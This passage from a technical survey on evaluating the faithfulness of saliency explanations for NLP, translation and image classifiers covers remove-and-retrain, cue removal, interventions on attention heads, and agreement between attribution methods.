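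Hase and colleagues point out that for a given model, the change to the input must have caused the drop, since the tester changed nothing else. The problem they see is that the size of the drop can depend on how a training run happens to treat inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and the tester "removes" a word by replacing it with a mask symbol that never occurred in training. Two training runs might both give "good" a positive probability of 0.95, while one gives the mask 0.50 and the other 0.90. The measured importance of "good" would then be 0.45 in one run and 0.05 in the other, although both runs learned the same thing about the word.

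Their remedy is to show the model incomplete texts during training. For each text in a batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar method and also checks whether each masked text still resembles the training data. Both methods let a tester judge explanations for one particular model, but only if its developers trained it this way. An already trained translation model would need further training first, and might then rely on different words.

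### Removing inputs and retraining

Hooker and colleagues instead retrain the model after each deletion, a method called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with a constant, and train five new networks from scratch on the changed images for each condition. They then compare the accuracy of these networks with that of networks trained after randomly chosen pixels were removed. A better ranking should reduce accuracy more.

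Rankings from the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than the single estimates it averages, but squaring the estimates before averaging them made it far better than random. These results are for images, so they do not contradict the benefit Ding and colleagues found from SmoothGrad in translation.

When an input contains redundant words, a good ranking can look bad after retraining. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may use only "great". If the tester masks that word and retrains, the new model can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy hardly changes. To address this, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) mask 10% of the words, retrain, rank the remaining words with the new model, and repeat in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. A good ranking method should then pick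 out "liked" in the second round.

The score is the area between the performance curves for random and ranked masking, divided by what that area would be if performance under ranked masking had dropped at once to its level with everything masked. The maximum is 100%, and zero means the ranking is no better than random. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT.

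| Task | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Long film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Short film reviews | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Inference | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Artificial stories | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

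No method is best for every dataset and model. On the inference task, integrated gradients are worse than random for the LSTM but the best method for RoBERTa. The results also bear on the dispute about attention, because Madsen and colleagues used the same datasets and kind of LSTM as Jain and Wallace, who had treated attention's weak correlation with gradients as evidence against attention. On long film reviews, however, the gradient ranking scores only 3.1, so the correlation there may be weak because the gradient ranking is poor.

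Masking can also leak the label. If the tester masks "bad" in negative reviews, where it is important, but leaves it in positive ones, the retrained model can learn that "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can only make a ranking look worse than it is.

A more serious weakness for bias testing is that retraining produces a different model from the one under investigation. Suppose a model predicts the gender of an Italian noun from the English occupation and ignores the pronoun. A faithful ranking puts the occupation first. But if the tester removes the occupations and retrains, the new model can learn to use the pronoun, and accuracy stays high. Removing the pronouns instead would lower accuracy, so an unfaithful ranking that puts the pronoun first would score better.

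In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove that a ranking can gain a better score while losing all information about the model. They also blurred saliency maps with two filters that had no access to the model. One filter improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the other in 74. The shape of the deleted area seems to explain this. After they deleted 90% of each bird photograph, the retrained model reached an accuracy of 62.0% if the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 5.3% if they formed one random rectangle.

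Whether a ranking beats random deletion therefore depends on how the random deletion is done. The same could happen with text, where losing a whole phrase may do more damage than losing scattered words. A fair control would delete random stretches of the same lengths as those the ranking selects.

### Retraining without the suspected cue

When a test suggests that a cue in the training data causes an error, the tester can remove or balance the cue, retrain the model and repeat the test. The sensitivity should disappear while other abilities remain. Shi and colleagues removed the training pairs with English in the Chinese half, and their retrained model no longer copied English letters. For a full validation, the tester would also retrain on data with the same number of random pairs removed, since a smaller dataset or a new training run could change the result. To check that other abilities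 remain, the tester would compare the models' BLEU on ordinary text and their accuracy on unrelated minimal pairs, such as those for negation.

Passing the original test after such a repair does not prove that the dependence is gone. Suppose an English–Italian model follows occupational stereotypes, and the tester trains it further on sentences in which every occupation appears equally often with "he" and "she". The table shows invented log-odds for the feminine noun before this training and for two possible outcomes afterward. The model writes the feminine when the value is positive.

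| | Mechanic, "he" | Mechanic, "she" | Nurse, "he" | Nurse, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| After, stronger response to the pronoun | −5 | +1 | −1 | +5 |
| After, no stereotype | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Before the extra training, the model gets only one sentence right in each pair, so its Minimal Pair Accuracy is 0%. Both repairs raise it to 100%. But after the first repair, the gap between "mechanic" and "nurse" with the same pronoun is still 4, so the stereotype remains, although the pronoun now outweighs it. If the only clue to gender were a first name that shifts the log-odds by 1 in either direction, the model from the first repair would again translate the mechanic as a man and the nurse as a woman.

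The tester can tell the two repairs apart by keeping the pronoun fixed, changing the occupation and measuring the log-odds. The instruction-tuned model TowerInstruct appears to resemble the first repair. It responded much more strongly to "she" than Llama 2 did, but its masculine default was only somewhat weaker.

The extra training can also teach a new shortcut. If every training sentence mentions only one person, the model may learn to make any occupation match the nearest pronoun. In the sentence about the cook and the housekeeper, "he" would then make both nouns masculine. A test that scores only the housekeeper would count this as a success. The tester should score both nouns and include occupations and sentence structures that were not in the extra training.

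Balancing the data may not remove the measured bias. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, reweighted the training data of text classifiers so that individual words were less predictive of the label. The retrained models still showed a significant part of the original bias. Serrano attributes this to the reweighting's side effects on more complex features, which the models could exploit. Translation data with equal numbers of male and female mechanics, for example, could still make "mechanic" mostly masculine in sentences with "repaired" and mostly feminine in sentences with "smiled". The classifiers were also pretrained on other text, which could be another source of bias.

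If the sensitivity persists after retraining, the suspected cue may still be the right one. The tester has to check that the new data are balanced for combinations of words as well as single words.

### Changing a component inside the network

A tester who thinks a component carries a cue can alter that component and measure the effect on the output. The tester also needs to alter other components for comparison, because damage almost anywhere in a network may change its predictions.

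Suppose one of 48 attention heads in an English–Italian encoder attends from the occupation to the pronoun. Changing "he" to "she" normally raises the log-odds of the feminine noun by 4.0. When the tester replaces the head's output with its average over many sentences, the same change raises them by only 1.2. Replacing any other head's output this way still leaves an increase of at least 3.5. This would be good evidence that the head carries information about the pronoun. If replacing any of ten other heads reduced the increase just as much, the head would have no special role. The tester should also check unrelated minimal pairs, because if replacing the head disrupts negation just as much, the head is probably needed for translation in general.

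Moradi and colleagues made a similar comparison in their experiment on German–English attention. Removing the largest attention weight changed most content words, but keeping it and making the others equal changed few. The position with the largest weight therefore mattered far more than the differences among the rest. Serrano altered attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that larger weights tended to have larger effects, but gradients predicted the effects better than the weights did.

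An intervention can miss a component that matters if another component compensates for it. It can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, the same objection that applies to deleting words. Replacing a head's output with an average, or with its output for the other sentence of a minimal pair, is less drastic than replacing it with zeros. The change should also be small. Removing the whole encoder, as in the encoder-free models described earlier, changes too much to isolate one cue.

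### Agreement with people

An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to the model. Edge detectors, for example, produce convincing maps without using any model. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' German–English word alignment comparison, the statistical aligner GIZA++ had a slightly lower AER than the Transformer's attention. This doesn't make GIZA++ a more faithful explanation of the Transformer, because it has no access to the Transformer. GIZA++ would also fail the randomisation check, because its links would stay the same if the Transformer's weights were random.

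Conversely, a faithful explanation can get a poor AER. This can happen when the model relied on the English it had already written, as with "gentlemen" after "ladies and". It can also happen because the word the annotators aligned may differ from the word the model would choose. In the same example from Ferrando and Costa-jussà, the German begins *Herr Kommissar* and the reference translation begins "Commissioner", but the model's most probable first word was "Mr". An explanation that traces "Mr" to *Herr* could be right about the model and still count as an alignment error.

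Medical images pose the same problem. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark in which seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. The methods may be poor, but the gap could also arise if the classifier relies on a hospital tag. A faithful saliency map should then highlight the tag and disagree with the radiologist, who marked the disease.

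### Agreement between saliency methods

Another common check is to compare several saliency methods on the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* says the same work found that LIME, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP often contradict one another. KernelSHAP estimates each feature's contribution from many versions of the input with some features removed. Because both papers cite the same work, they are not independent evidence.

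*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six explanation methods on two BERT-based classifiers and argues that a method can systematically favour certain words or positions, depending on the model and the random seed. For example, a high score for the first word of a sentence might reflect such a preference. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compares explanations from pairs of training runs. The speech classifiers agreed on the vast majority of inputs, but their explanations generally did not match well. The explanations could be unreliable, or the classifiers could have reached the same answers from different parts of the recording.

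Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that many methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. For example, gradient times embedding and the mean absolute gradient can give the same word different scores. Before interpreting a disagreement, a tester should check that both methods explain the same output, score the same units (words or pieces of words) and use the same baseline.

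Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful either, because the methods can share a flaw. Multiplying the gradient by a word's embedding and removing the word by zeroing its embedding both compare the word with a vector of zeros. If the model responds oddly to that vector, the two methods may agree on a wrong explanation.
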